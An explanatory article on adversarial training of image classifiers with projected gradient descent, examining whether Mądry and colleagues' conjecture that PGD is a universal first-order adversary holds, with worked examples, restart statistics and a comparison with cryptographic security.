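# Does adversarial training with projected gradient descent protect against all first-order attacks?

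## Adversarial examples, PGD and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The usual setting is image classification. A neural network may label a photograph correctly, then report a different object with high confidence after each pixel is changed by an amount that a person would hardly notice. Adversarial training, the standard defence, creates such altered images during training and teaches the network the right labels for them. *Robust Alignment* (2026) still says that researchers widely regard it as the most effective defence in practice.

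The version of adversarial training in general use comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which trained classifiers against projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that raises the network's error in many small steps. The paper also conjectured that no attack using only gradients does much better than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand those attacks too. Judging that claim requires knowing what the attacker may change, what PGD computes, and what accuracy measured under attack can prove.

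### What the attacker may change

A classifier takes an image $x$, a list of $d$ pixel values, scores each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, a list of $d$ small changes, chosen from a perturbation set $S$ agreed on beforehand. If $y$ is the correct label for $x$, then $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example when $\delta$ is in $S$ and the classifier's output for $x+\delta$ is not $y$. Researchers typically choose $S$ small enough that $y$ remains the correct label for every perturbation in it (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021, *RobustBench*). Otherwise, a changed output might not be a mistake.

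Most work measures the size of $\delta$ with one of two norms:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2},$$

and allows every $\delta$ whose norm is at most some radius $\varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm the attacker may change all the pixels at once, each by up to $\varepsilon$ and independently of its neighbours. The $\ell_2$ norm limits the overall length of the change instead, so that a big change in one place leaves less for the rest.

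The difference is larger than it may look. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each with 3,072 pixel values. For this dataset the RobustBench leaderboard uses radii of 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ (eight of the 255 steps of brightness) and 0.5 in $\ell_2$, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Shift all 3,072 values by 8/255 and the $\ell_2$ length of the change is about 1.74, well outside the $\ell_2$ limit. Shift a single value by 0.5 and the change just fits the $\ell_2$ limit while exceeding the $\ell_\infty$ limit sixteenfold. A statement about robustness therefore means little without its norm and radius. (Neither norm is a good model of human vision. Researchers use them because they are precise and easy to compute with.)

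*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why such small changes matter, starting from a linear model whose score is a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of the pixel values. Moving every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon n m$, where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average absolute weight. No value changes by more than $\varepsilon$, but the effect on the score grows with $n$. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values and a radius of 8/255, the score rises by about 96 times the average absolute weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, which is also why it makes poor training material. A network trained on images with random noise added to each pixel still misclassified 86% or more of the paper's adversarial examples.

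### The loss, its gradient and the margin

An attacker can choose a direction using the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on an image $x$ with correct label $y$. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ to adjust the weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, instead. This gradient has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes it efficiently.

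A first-order attack gets information about the network only from values and gradients of this kind, while a gradient-free attack uses only the network's outputs.

What the attacker ultimately wants is a wrong answer, and for that the relevant quantity is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others:

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x).$$

Suppose a picture of a cat scores 4.1 for "cat" and 3.6 for "dog", with everything else lower. The margin is 0.5. If a perturbation changes the scores to 3.9 and 4.3, the margin becomes −0.4 and the network makes an error. Gradient methods can't use the count of errors because it is flat almost everywhere and then jumps, so attackers maximize a differentiable surrogate loss instead, most often cross-entropy. With two classes this substitution is harmless, because cross-entropy equals $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$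 is the margin, and rises exactly when the margin falls. With ten classes, cross-entropy can rise even when the margin does not fall.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the images as they are. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss at each image with the worst loss that the attacker could cause there:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

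In the inner maximization, the attacker searches the perturbation set for the change to a fixed image that gives a fixed network the highest loss. In the outer minimization, the defender searches for weights that make this maximum loss small on average over images $x$ and labels $y$ from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$.

If a network brought $\rho$ close to zero, its loss would be small on nearly every image under every allowed perturbation, however the attacker searched for one. But this guarantee depends on the true maximum of the loss over $\delta$, and a deep network's loss is not concave in $\delta$. It can have many separate peaks, and a method that climbs one of them is not guaranteed to reach the highest. The outer problem is also non-convex. In practice, training uses the perturbations that the chosen attack finds and gives no guarantee against those it misses.

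### From FGSM to PGD

The cheapest approximation to the inner maximization is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It takes one step of full size:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

The rule follows from treating the loss as linear near $x$. If $g$ is the gradient, the perturbation changes the loss by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm lets the attacker set each $\delta_i$ separately between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so the best choice is $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, which increases the loss by about $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the corresponding result for other norms from Hölder's inequality.

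For logistic regression, a linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact optimal perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image is perturbed, so the gradient signs at the original image may be wrong partway through the step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the best possible perturbation.

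PGD recomputes the gradient along the way. Its update rule is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size smaller than $\varepsilon$ and $\Pi_{x+S}$ means "return to the nearest allowed image". (Mądry and colleagues print $x$ in place of $x^t$ inside the gradient. They mean the current image, as in Zhao's version of the formula.) The word "descent" is a convention: climbing the loss is the same as descending on its negative. A full attack goes like this:

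1. Pick a random starting image $x^0$ within the perturbation set around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every pixel by $\alpha$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
3. Project. For $\ell_\infty$ this means clipping each pixel to the interval from $x_i-\varepsilon$ to $x_i+\varepsilon$, and also to the valid range of brightness. For $\ell_2$ it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length $\varepsilon$ if it has grown longer.
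4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. Then, if the budget allows, restart from a new random image. The attack succeeds if any of the runs produces an error.

For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.03$, a pixel with an original value of 0.50 may move between 0.47 and 0.53. If $\alpha = 0.01$, the random start is 0.515 and the gradient is positive throughout, the first step takes the pixel to 0.525. The second would take it to 0.535, which is out of bounds, so the projection puts it at 0.530. Every later step pushes it to 0.540, and the projection brings it back to 0.530.

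FGSM would have moved this pixel from 0.50 to 0.53 in one step, so PGD's extra steps made no difference here. They are useful when the sign of a pixel's gradient changes between steps. If changes to other pixels made this pixel's gradient negative, the next step would lower its value to 0.520, and it could end up anywhere in its interval. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image and moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient to one end of its interval.

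Random starts matter because, when the loss has many local maxima, the starting point can determine which one PGD climbs toward. Running PGD from several starts samples more of them.

### The training loop

PGD adversarial training runs this attack at every step of ordinary training. For each update, the program draws a batch of images and runs PGD on every image while holding the current weights fixed. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed images, keeping the original labels, and takes one step of stochastic gradient descent. For the next batch, it runs PGD against the new weights, because a fixed set of adversarial examples would soon become outdated as the network changed.

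Mądry and colleagues used a random start but no restarts during training. Training passes over the data many times, and each image gets a new starting point on each pass.

Their two settings became reference points for later work:

| Dataset | Pixel scale | Radius ε (ℓ∞) | PGD steps in training | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 40 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 0 to 255 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

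With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the MNIST radius is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 radius. The larger radius is workable because MNIST images are nearly black and white, so a digit stays legible even when an attack adds a lot of grey. But the radius can't usefully exceed 0.5, because an attacker could then turn every image into the same uniform grey.

In both settings the steps add up to more than the radius (0.4 against 0.3 on MNIST, and 14 against 8 on CIFAR-10), so a pixel that starts at its original value can reach either end of its interval. No pixel can cross the interval's full width, which is 0.6 for a mid-grey MNIST pixel and 16 on CIFAR-10, so a pixel that randomly starts near one end may not reach the other.

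Adversarial training with PGD takes eight gradient computations per batch on CIFAR-10 and 41 on MNIST, where ordinary training takes one, because each PGD step needs its own gradient and the weight update needs one more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples in 2014. This takes far less computation, but at larger radii it can leave a network defenceless against PGD.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, replacing ordinary training with PGD training raised a wide network's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered test images from 95.2% to 87.3%. This loss of accuracy on unaltered images has persisted. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture and found that the robust models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate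 on these images on average.

### Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy

The 45.8% is a robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a named attack. If PGD finds an adversarial example for an image, the network is vulnerable on that image, but PGD can also miss adversarial examples that exist. Robust accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on the share of images on which the network is safe. A stronger attack can lower this bound but not raise it.

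Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set up a public contest, *mnist challenge*, to attack one PGD-trained MNIST network. With the same weights throughout, the network's accuracy was 96.36% under FGSM, 92.52% under a single run of 100-step PGD, and 89.62% under PGD with 50 restarts. The best attack submitted, in 2021, reduced it to 88.00%.

For this reason researchers now prefer a fixed set of attacks to a single one. AutoAttack, the standard in RobustBench, runs two variants of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, and a gradient-free attack. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack at radius 8/255. The second figure is only an upper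 bound on the model's accuracy under attack at that radius, because other attacks might break more images.

A certificate for an image is a proof that the margin stays positive over the entire perturbation set, so no attack within that set can succeed on that image, including attacks not yet invented. One simple kind bounds how fast the margin can change. If the margin can fall by at most $K$ per unit of perturbation and exceeds $K\varepsilon$ at the original image, it stays positive under every allowed perturbation. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate.

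Suppose that out of 100 test images, an attack leaves 52 correctly classified, and a certification method proves 30 of them safe. The true number of robust images lies between 30 and 52, because the attack failed on the other 22 but the method did not prove them safe. Computing the exact number is generally infeasible because, as Croce and colleagues note, the problem is NP-hard for $\ell_p$ perturbation sets even with single-layer networks.

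The undecided region can be wide, particularly for networks not trained with certification in mind. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports an adversarially trained network that resisted PGD well, but the bound from the paper's certificate was far from the bound that PGD gave. Such a gap can come from a loose proof or from adversarial examples that PGD failed to find, and the two bounds alone are not enough to determine which.

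## What the universality conjecture says

In section 3.2 of their paper, Mądry and colleagues conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD".

Mądry and colleagues based the universality conjecture on an experiment in which they ran PGD from many random starting points around the same image. The runs ended far apart in the perturbation set but at similar losses. They took this to suggest that a network robust to PGD would be robust to every attack that relies on first-order information. They acknowledged that the experiment does not rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss, but claimed that gradient methods would have trouble finding any that exist.

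### A claim about attacks, about defence or about security

According to the conjecture, if PGD and another gradient attack search the same perturbation set for a given network and image, the other attack's loss will not be much higher than PGD's. This could be true of a network with no robustness. For example, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network keeps 3.5% accuracy under PGD, and the conjecture implies only that another gradient attack could hardly reduce it further.

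The claim about defence is that a network that withstands PGD withstands every first-order attack. No network in the paper withstands PGD on every image, so the claim has to be about the share of images a network still classifies correctly under attack. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 45.8%. If the claim is right, its accuracy under the best first-order attack would be close to that.

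The defence claim does not follow from the attack claim alone, because the defence claim is about errors and the attack claim is about losses. When the cross-entropy is below about 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability, so the model must classify the image correctly. If PGD can push the loss at some image only to 0.20 and a rival reaches 0.30, both attacks have failed. The same gain of 0.10 can matter at another image. If PGD reaches 0.65 and the rival 0.75, the probability of the correct class drops from 52% to 47%, and another class may now be ahead. A rival may also find far higher losses on images that are already misclassified under PGD, which would refute the attack claim without changing the robust accuracy.

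The claim about security is the most ambitious. Mądry and colleagues write that their ideas "chart the way" towards models with guaranteed robustness, and that a network trained to withstand PGD will withstand "a wide range of attacks that encompasses all current approaches". A strict guarantee requires a small loss under every allowed perturbation, as in the min-max objective. The conjecture doesn't provide that, because it concerns only what gradient methods find. An isolated maximum they miss may still be an adversarial example, and an attacker might find it with an exact solver or a lucky guess. At most, the conjecture supports the claim that gradient-based attacks will fail.

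These claims also depend on which version of PGD is meant. In the paper's MNIST tests, the PGD-trained network kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from a single start, but 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. The longer attack computes about fifty times as many gradients. An attack that beats the short version while using as many gradients as the long one therefore doesn't refute the claims. A fair comparison holds the attack budget fixed, meaning both attacks get the same perturbation set and number of gradient evaluations.

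### How the wording changed between versions

Mądry and colleagues revised the paper after it first appeared in 2017. The sentence containing the conjecture is the same in an early preprint, the version published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2018, and the September 2019 preprint, but the claims around it differ.

| Version | Guarantee described in the abstract | PGD in the list of contributions | Experiments on other attacks |
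|---|---|---|---|
| Early preprint | "a concrete, general guarantee" | an "optimal" first-order adversary | give "more experimental evidence" |
| ICLR 2018 | protection against "a well-defined class of adversaries" | an "optimal" first-order adversary | the hypothesis "is validated" |
| Preprint, September 2019 | protection against "any adversary" | a "reliable" first-order adversary | give "more experimental evidence" |

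The version that Mądry and colleagues published at ICLR is more cautious than the 2019 preprint in its abstract, which gives a narrower guarantee, but less cautious in its body, which makes a stronger statement about the evidence.

Both later abstracts describe a guarantee that "would protect" against "any adversary". This claim is easier to defend than it looks, because solving the min-max problem would protect against every attack inside the perturbation set, though not against an attacker who rotates the image or exceeds the radius. The conjecture concerns the separate question of whether PGD comes close enough to solving that problem. Both abstracts then propose robustness to a first-order adversary as a natural security guarantee, so someone who reads only the abstract can easily confuse this with the guarantee against any adversary.

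The word "validated" is harder to defend. The experiments that Mądry and colleagues cite for it used FGSM, PGD with different numbers of steps and restarts, PGD on a different loss function, and adversarial examples made on other networks. The results are some evidence for the conjecture, but it covers every first-order attack and the experiments tested only a handful, so they don't show what a better-designed attack would do.

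### How a conjecture became a fact

The paper's labels for PGD probably helped the claim to spread. Different versions of the paper call PGD a "universal", "ultimate" or "complete" first-order adversary, usually in quotation marks. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field, lists "Complete First Order Adversary" as the name of the attack.

Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018) begin the abstract of *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* by stating that recent work "has shown" PGD to be a universal first-order adversary. They later call this a "fact" and infer from it that robustness to PGD should give robustness to all first-order attacks. They are more careful in the introduction, where they call the claim a "hypothesis" and write that Mądry and colleagues "suggest" it. The paper's main contribution, however, is a gradient attack that does better than PGD on the same networks.

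Similarly, Liu and Tsang (2020) write in *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* that PGD "is shown to be the universal first-order adversary", and that a network trained on PGD examples "is robust to any first-order attack". They then present a first-order attack that is slightly stronger than PGD. This does not strictly contradict the original conjecture, which allows for insignificant improvements. But their restatement omits that allowance, and it calls networks robust without qualification even though PGD itself can fool them on some images. *Adaptive Modeling Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) is a little more cautious, calling PGD "arguably" the best universal first-order adversary and saying that models robust to it "should be" robust to all the others.

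More recent papers tend to attribute the claim properly but make it stronger. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, used PGD to attack two models that answer questions about images. They credit Mądry and colleagues with the argument that PGD is a universal first-order adversary "capable of finding the worst-case perturbation". *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) treats the similar losses from different starting points as a sign that PGD reliably approximates the worst case "within the first-order threat model". The claim is still too strong with that qualification, because the worst perturbation depends on the network, the image and the perturbation set, not on how the attacker searches. Mądry and colleagues explicitly allowed that there may be worse maxima than any PGD finds. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz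 Training* (2026) is closer to their claim, saying that PGD with random restarts approximates the strongest first-order adversary.

*MixTrain* (2018), a paper on training networks whose robustness can be proved, keeps the qualification that others dropped. It uses the term "estimated robust accuracy" for the share of images that survive known first-order attacks. It also notes that PGD training assumes that starting from a random point for each batch gives a good solution to the inner maximization.

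### What counts as a first-order attack

Defining a first-order attack as one that uses no information about the network except gradients is too broad for the conjecture. Suppose that for some network and image there is an adversarial perturbation $\delta^*$ that PGD misses. A program that computes one gradient, ignores it and outputs $\delta^*$ meets the definition and beats PGD. The programmer must already know $\delta^*$, but the definition doesn't restrict how they found it. Under this definition, "no first-order attack beats PGD" on a single fixed network therefore means the same as "PGD finds the highest loss there is". The caveat about isolated maxima excludes that claim from the conjecture.

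The example is artificial, but attackers do something like it. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a separate network, runs PGD on it, and submits the resulting image to the target. The perturbation is therefore fixed in advance, without using the target's gradients. Mądry and colleagues tried this on their CIFAR-10 network using an independently trained copy. Accuracy fell to 64.2%, compared with 50.0% when they ran the same 7-step attack on the network itself, so the copy's gradients helped the attacker, but less than the target's own did.

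A second problem is that the definition doesn't limit the number of queries. With 8-bit images and a radius of 8, each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image has at most 17 allowed settings, which makes about $10^{3780}$ possible images. A program that evaluated the loss at every one of them would find the true maximum using only loss values, so it fits the definition even though it would never finish.

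Optimization theory has a standard device for such cases, the oracle model. Write $h(\delta) = L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ for the loss as a function of the perturbation, with the network and the image fixed. The attacker can't inspect $h$. They submit a perturbation $\delta_t$ to an oracle, which returns the value $h(\delta_t)$ and the gradient $\nabla h(\delta_t)$, and they choose the next query from the answers so far:

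$$\delta_{t+1} = A_t\big(\delta_1, h(\delta_1), \nabla h(\delta_1), \ldots, \delta_t, h(\delta_t), \nabla h(\delta_t)\big).$$

After $T$ queries the attack outputs a perturbation $\delta_A$. The rules $A_t$ may involve random choices, but the attacker must fix the rules before learning which network and image to attack. PGD is one such attack. It uses little of what the oracle returns, since each step depends only on the current position and the signs of the latest gradient.

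Let $P$ be a distribution over pairs of a trained network and a test image. The attack claim then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\left[h(\delta_A)\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\left[h(\delta_{\text{PGD}})\right] + \eta \quad \text{for every attack } A \text{ with } T \text{ queries},$$

where PGD also gets $T$ queries and $\eta$ is the largest improvement that does not count as significant. For the defence claim, replace the expected loss on each side with the probability that the margin is negative. Mądry and colleagues specify neither $T$ nor $\eta$, so this is a way of making their sentence exact and not something they wrote. It does dispose of the program that outputs $\delta^*$. A perturbation tailored to one network and one image is a poor guess for the next pair that $P$ produces. If some fixed perturbation did work across many networks, it would be a real attack and ought to count.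 Transfer attacks stay in the class, as attacks that make no queries to the target.

The definition still has a loophole because the oracle model counts the attacker's queries but not the computation between them. In principle, an attacker could use the answers to work out the network's weights, then search a reconstructed copy for years without another query. The definition also needs a limit on computation to exclude this.

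Once there are limits, the boundary between first-order attacks and their neighbours turns out to be largely a matter of cost. *MixTrain* describes the class as attackers who use gradients in arbitrary ways but use no higher-order gradients. Yet two gradients taken close together already contain second-order information, because for a small number $r$ and a direction $v$,

$$\frac{\nabla h(\delta + r v) - \nabla h(\delta)}{r} \approx \nabla^2 h(\delta)\, v$$

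wherever the second derivatives exist. An attacker can therefore approximate a second-order method by paying for extra gradients. The ICLR version of the paper makes the corresponding point about attackers with no gradients at all: they can estimate them from finite differences. On CIFAR-10 the simplest way of doing this takes 3,073 evaluations of the loss per gradient, or about 61,000 for a 20-step PGD attack.

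The exact version of the conjecture can also be true of a network that is not safe. Splitting each pixel's interval in half divides the perturbation set into $2^{3072}$ cells, roughly $10^{925}$. If the loss is low and flat everywhere except for one narrow peak inside a randomly chosen cell, the oracle gives the same uninformative answer to every query until one lands on the peak. An attack with $T$ queries and one final output finds the peak with probability at most $(T+1)/2^{3072}$. PGD is then practically as good as any other first-order attack, but an adversarial example still exists. So if no first-order attack beats PGD on some network, PGD may be an excellent optimizer there, or the gradients may be useless to every attack. Training can push a real network some way towards having useless gradients, which researchers call gradient masking.

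### The comparison with cryptography

Mądry and colleagues defend the restriction to first-order attackers by comparing it with cryptography's restriction to polynomially bounded adversaries. Cryptographers claim that no attacker can read an encrypted message in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the key length. They rarely claim that nobody could ever read it, since anyone who tried all $2^{128}$ possible values of a 128-bit key, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, would succeed.

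The comparison with cryptography helps explain the caveat about isolated maxima. An encryption system is secure if finding its secret key takes too much computation, even though the key exists. Similarly, a network could have adversarial examples and still be safe in practice because no feasible search finds them. The comparison also shows how general the claim about first-order attacks should be, since a cryptographic claim covers every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has invented yet.

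Cryptographers can support the security of some encryption schemes with a reduction, but the conjecture has none. A reduction is a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could use the same method to solve another problem, which for certain schemes is factoring large integers. Mathematicians have long looked for a fast way to factor on ordinary computers without finding one, so the evidence for these schemes' security doesn't depend on their designers' own failed attempts to break them. Mądry and colleagues offer no hard problem that an attacker would have to solve to beat PGD on a trained network. The support for their conjecture is the record of attacks on networks like theirs, which in 2017 was short.

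The NP-hardness result that Croce and colleagues mention does not fill the gap. If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists assume, it rules out an efficient method that finds the exact answer for every network. But an attacker needs to succeed on only one particular network, which may be easy to attack. Cryptography requires problems that are hard for nearly every randomly generated key, and nobody has shown comparable hardness for PGD-trained networks.

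Cryptography differs in two more ways. First, cryptographers can lengthen a key, which makes an attack enormously harder while adding little computation to legitimate use. A CIFAR-10 classifier has no comparable setting, and "polynomial time" has no clear meaning for one network with a fixed number of pixels. Second, a cryptographic adversary can use any efficient method on everything that is public, whereas the first-order attacker has the complete network but may examine it only through gradients, a restriction that nothing enforces. Mądry and colleagues argue that nearly all optimization in machine learning uses first-order methods, which makes the class "in some sense, universal for the current practice of deep learning". That is a reasonable forecast of what most attackers will try, but practice can change. They say they chose this class because the field did not yet thoroughly understand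 the computational complexity of many of its problems.

### The premises

Without a reduction, the case for the conjecture rests on separate premises, most of them empirical. Some concern PGD as an attack, and the others are needed to link a good attack to a safe network.

1. **The maxima that PGD finds have similar values.** From different starting points PGD reaches different perturbations, but the loss is about the same at each. Mądry and colleagues tested this directly.
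2. **High loss means misclassification.** If the surrogate loss and the margin come apart, PGD can do its job well and still miss errors.
3. **Other first-order attacks do no better.** The restarts show where PGD tends to end up. An attack with another loss function, step rule or choice of starting points might end up somewhere else, so this premise needs evidence of its own.
4. **All this stays true after training against PGD.** Training adjusts the weights until PGD does badly. One way to bring that about is to remove the adversarial examples, and another is to make them hard for PGD in particular to find.
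5. **Training lowers the true worst-case loss.** Each update reduces the loss at the perturbations PGD has just found. The highest loss in the perturbation set may be somewhere else, and an update could leave it unchanged or raise it.
6. **The result carries over to new inputs.** A network can resist attack on the images it trained on and fail on images it has never seen.

The attack claim requires only that the maxima are similar and that no better first-order attack exists, on whichever networks the claim is meant to cover. The defence claim also requires the link between loss and error, and all of these premises must hold on networks trained against PGD. Even all six premises together would not give a guarantee on unseen images, because none of them rules out a maximum that gradient methods cannot reach.

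## Whether the maxima PGD finds are close to the best

The universality conjecture is based on the finding that PGD runs from different starting points end at similar losses. The strength of this evidence depends on why the losses are similar.

### The restart experiments

Mądry and colleagues took images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and ran PGD 20 times on each, starting from points drawn uniformly from the $\ell_\infty$ perturbation set. They plotted the cross-entropy loss after each step. The loss rose at a similar pace in all the runs and levelled off after a few steps, and the curves were closest together on CIFAR-10. The loss levelled off much lower on PGD-trained networks than on networks with ordinary training.

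Because twenty runs can easily miss a rare outcome, the second experiment used 100,000 random starts around each of five images per dataset, and each run continued until its loss stopped rising. The final losses formed narrow histograms without outliers, again for both kinds of training.

A narrow histogram could simply mean that all the runs had climbed the same peak. To check, Mądry and colleagues measured the $\ell_2$ distances and angles between the end points. The distances were close to the expected distance between two random points in the perturbation set. If two points are uniformly random, their squared difference in each pixel averages $2\varepsilon^2/3$, so they lie about

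$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2d/3}$$

apart. For CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 this is 1.42, while the two most distant points in the set are 3.48 apart. The angles were close to 90°, which is typical of unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions usually come within a degree or so of a right angle.

On their own, these measurements are weak evidence of separate peaks, because the random starting points are already just as far apart and at the same angles. Mądry and colleagues also measured the loss along the straight line between two end points and found that it was convex. It was lower in the middle than at the ends by a constant factor, but still considerably higher than at a random point. This better evidence suggests that the runs do end on different peaks.

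They also found adversarial perturbations whose inner product with the gradient at the original image was negative. A linear approximation at that image would predict that these perturbations lower the loss, so the loss surface must curve considerably within the perturbation set. This curvature is a reason to prefer PGD over FGSM, but it also raises the concern that PGD may miss higher maxima.

Isolated higher maxima may still exist. Mądry and colleagues doubt that gradient methods could find any, because a large number of restarts found none. But all those restarts used the same update rule and loss, and drew their starting points from the same uniform distribution.

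### What agreement between runs can show

When many runs reach similar losses, PGD is consistent, but all of the runs may still miss a higher maximum because every starting point could lead away from it.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single input value and a linear classifier with three classes. The attack tries to raise the best wrong score relative to the correct one. Increasing the input brings one wrong class closer to the correct one, but not close enough to cause an error within the radius. Decreasing it lets the other wrong class overtake the correct one. A run that starts above the original value therefore moves to the upper end of the interval and fails, while one that starts below it moves to the lower end and succeeds. Each start has an even chance of succeeding, so two starts find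 the error with probability 75%. In a harder version of the example, two starts find it only 25% of the time.

If PGD reached the lower maximum from 99.9% of the interval, almost every run would end at the same harmless loss, and a histogram of the results would be very narrow. The convex dips in loss that Mądry and colleagues observed between maxima don't rule out a higher maximum that PGD rarely finds either. For any linear classifier, cross-entropy is a convex function of the input, so the loss dips this way between two maxima whether or not either is the highest.

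The number of restarts needed to find a rare maximum is easy to work out. If a single start succeeds with probability $p$, then $n$ independent starts succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If one start in 1,000 reaches a higher maximum, 20 starts have about a 2% chance of finding it, and 1,000 starts have about a 63% chance. A 95% chance takes roughly 3,000 starts. The 20-run loss curves therefore provide very little evidence about rare maxima. The histograms provide much more for the images they cover, because 100,000 starts would almost certainly have found such a maximum. When none of them finds a higher maximum, the success rate per start is below about 1 in 33,000, with 95% confidence.

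The weakness of the histograms is that they cover only five images. If 10% of the images in a dataset had a better maximum that PGD usually misses, five randomly chosen images would have a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) of including none of them.

Some maxima may also be out of reach of any feasible number of random starts. If PGD reaches a maximum only when every pixel value starts within a particular 99% of its interval, the condition is easy to meet for one value, but the probability that all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image meet it is $0.99^{3072}$, about 4 in $10^{14}$. The set of starts that lead to a real maximum may be much larger. If it depends on a single condition, such as which side of a plane the start lies on, it could contain half of all starts. Nobody can tell how large the set is from the runs that missed the maximum.

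### More steps and more starts on MNIST

The accuracy results in the same paper show that restarts do matter for some images. Mądry and colleagues attacked their PGD-trained MNIST network with four versions of PGD at radius 0.3:

| PGD steps | Accuracy, 1 start | Accuracy, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

The error rate rises from 6.8% with the weakest version of PGD to 10.7% with the strongest. With 40 steps, using 20 starts instead of one causes errors on about 280 more of the 10,000 test images. PGD could find adversarial examples for those images, but one run was not enough.

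This fall in accuracy is compatible with narrow histograms, because runs with only slightly different losses can end on either side of the point at which the network makes an error. The fall also requires only a few images to be sensitive to the starting point. Suppose that each start succeeds with probability 10% on the sensitive images, and that on every other image either all starts succeed or none does. A single start would leave 90% of the sensitive images correctly classified, but 20 starts would leave only 12%. Accuracy would then drop by 2.8 points if 3.6% of the test images were sensitive. Five randomly chosen images would include no sensitive one 83% of the time, so the histograms would probably not have revealed the problem.

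A simpler explanation for the gain from extra steps is that, at the step size used in training, 40 steps can be too few to move a pixel across its whole interval, while 100 are always enough. The histogram runs continued until the loss stopped rising, so their agreement applies to a longer attack than the 40-step one used in training.

Later tests with far more computation found more errors, but at a falling rate. On the network from the public MNIST contest, PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts had left 89.62% accuracy. Gowal and colleagues reduced this to 89.03% by tuning the other settings, and to 88.21% with 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts. The last attack computes 360 times as many gradients as the original and lowers accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Measuring this network with the original attack would therefore have slightly overestimated its robustness.

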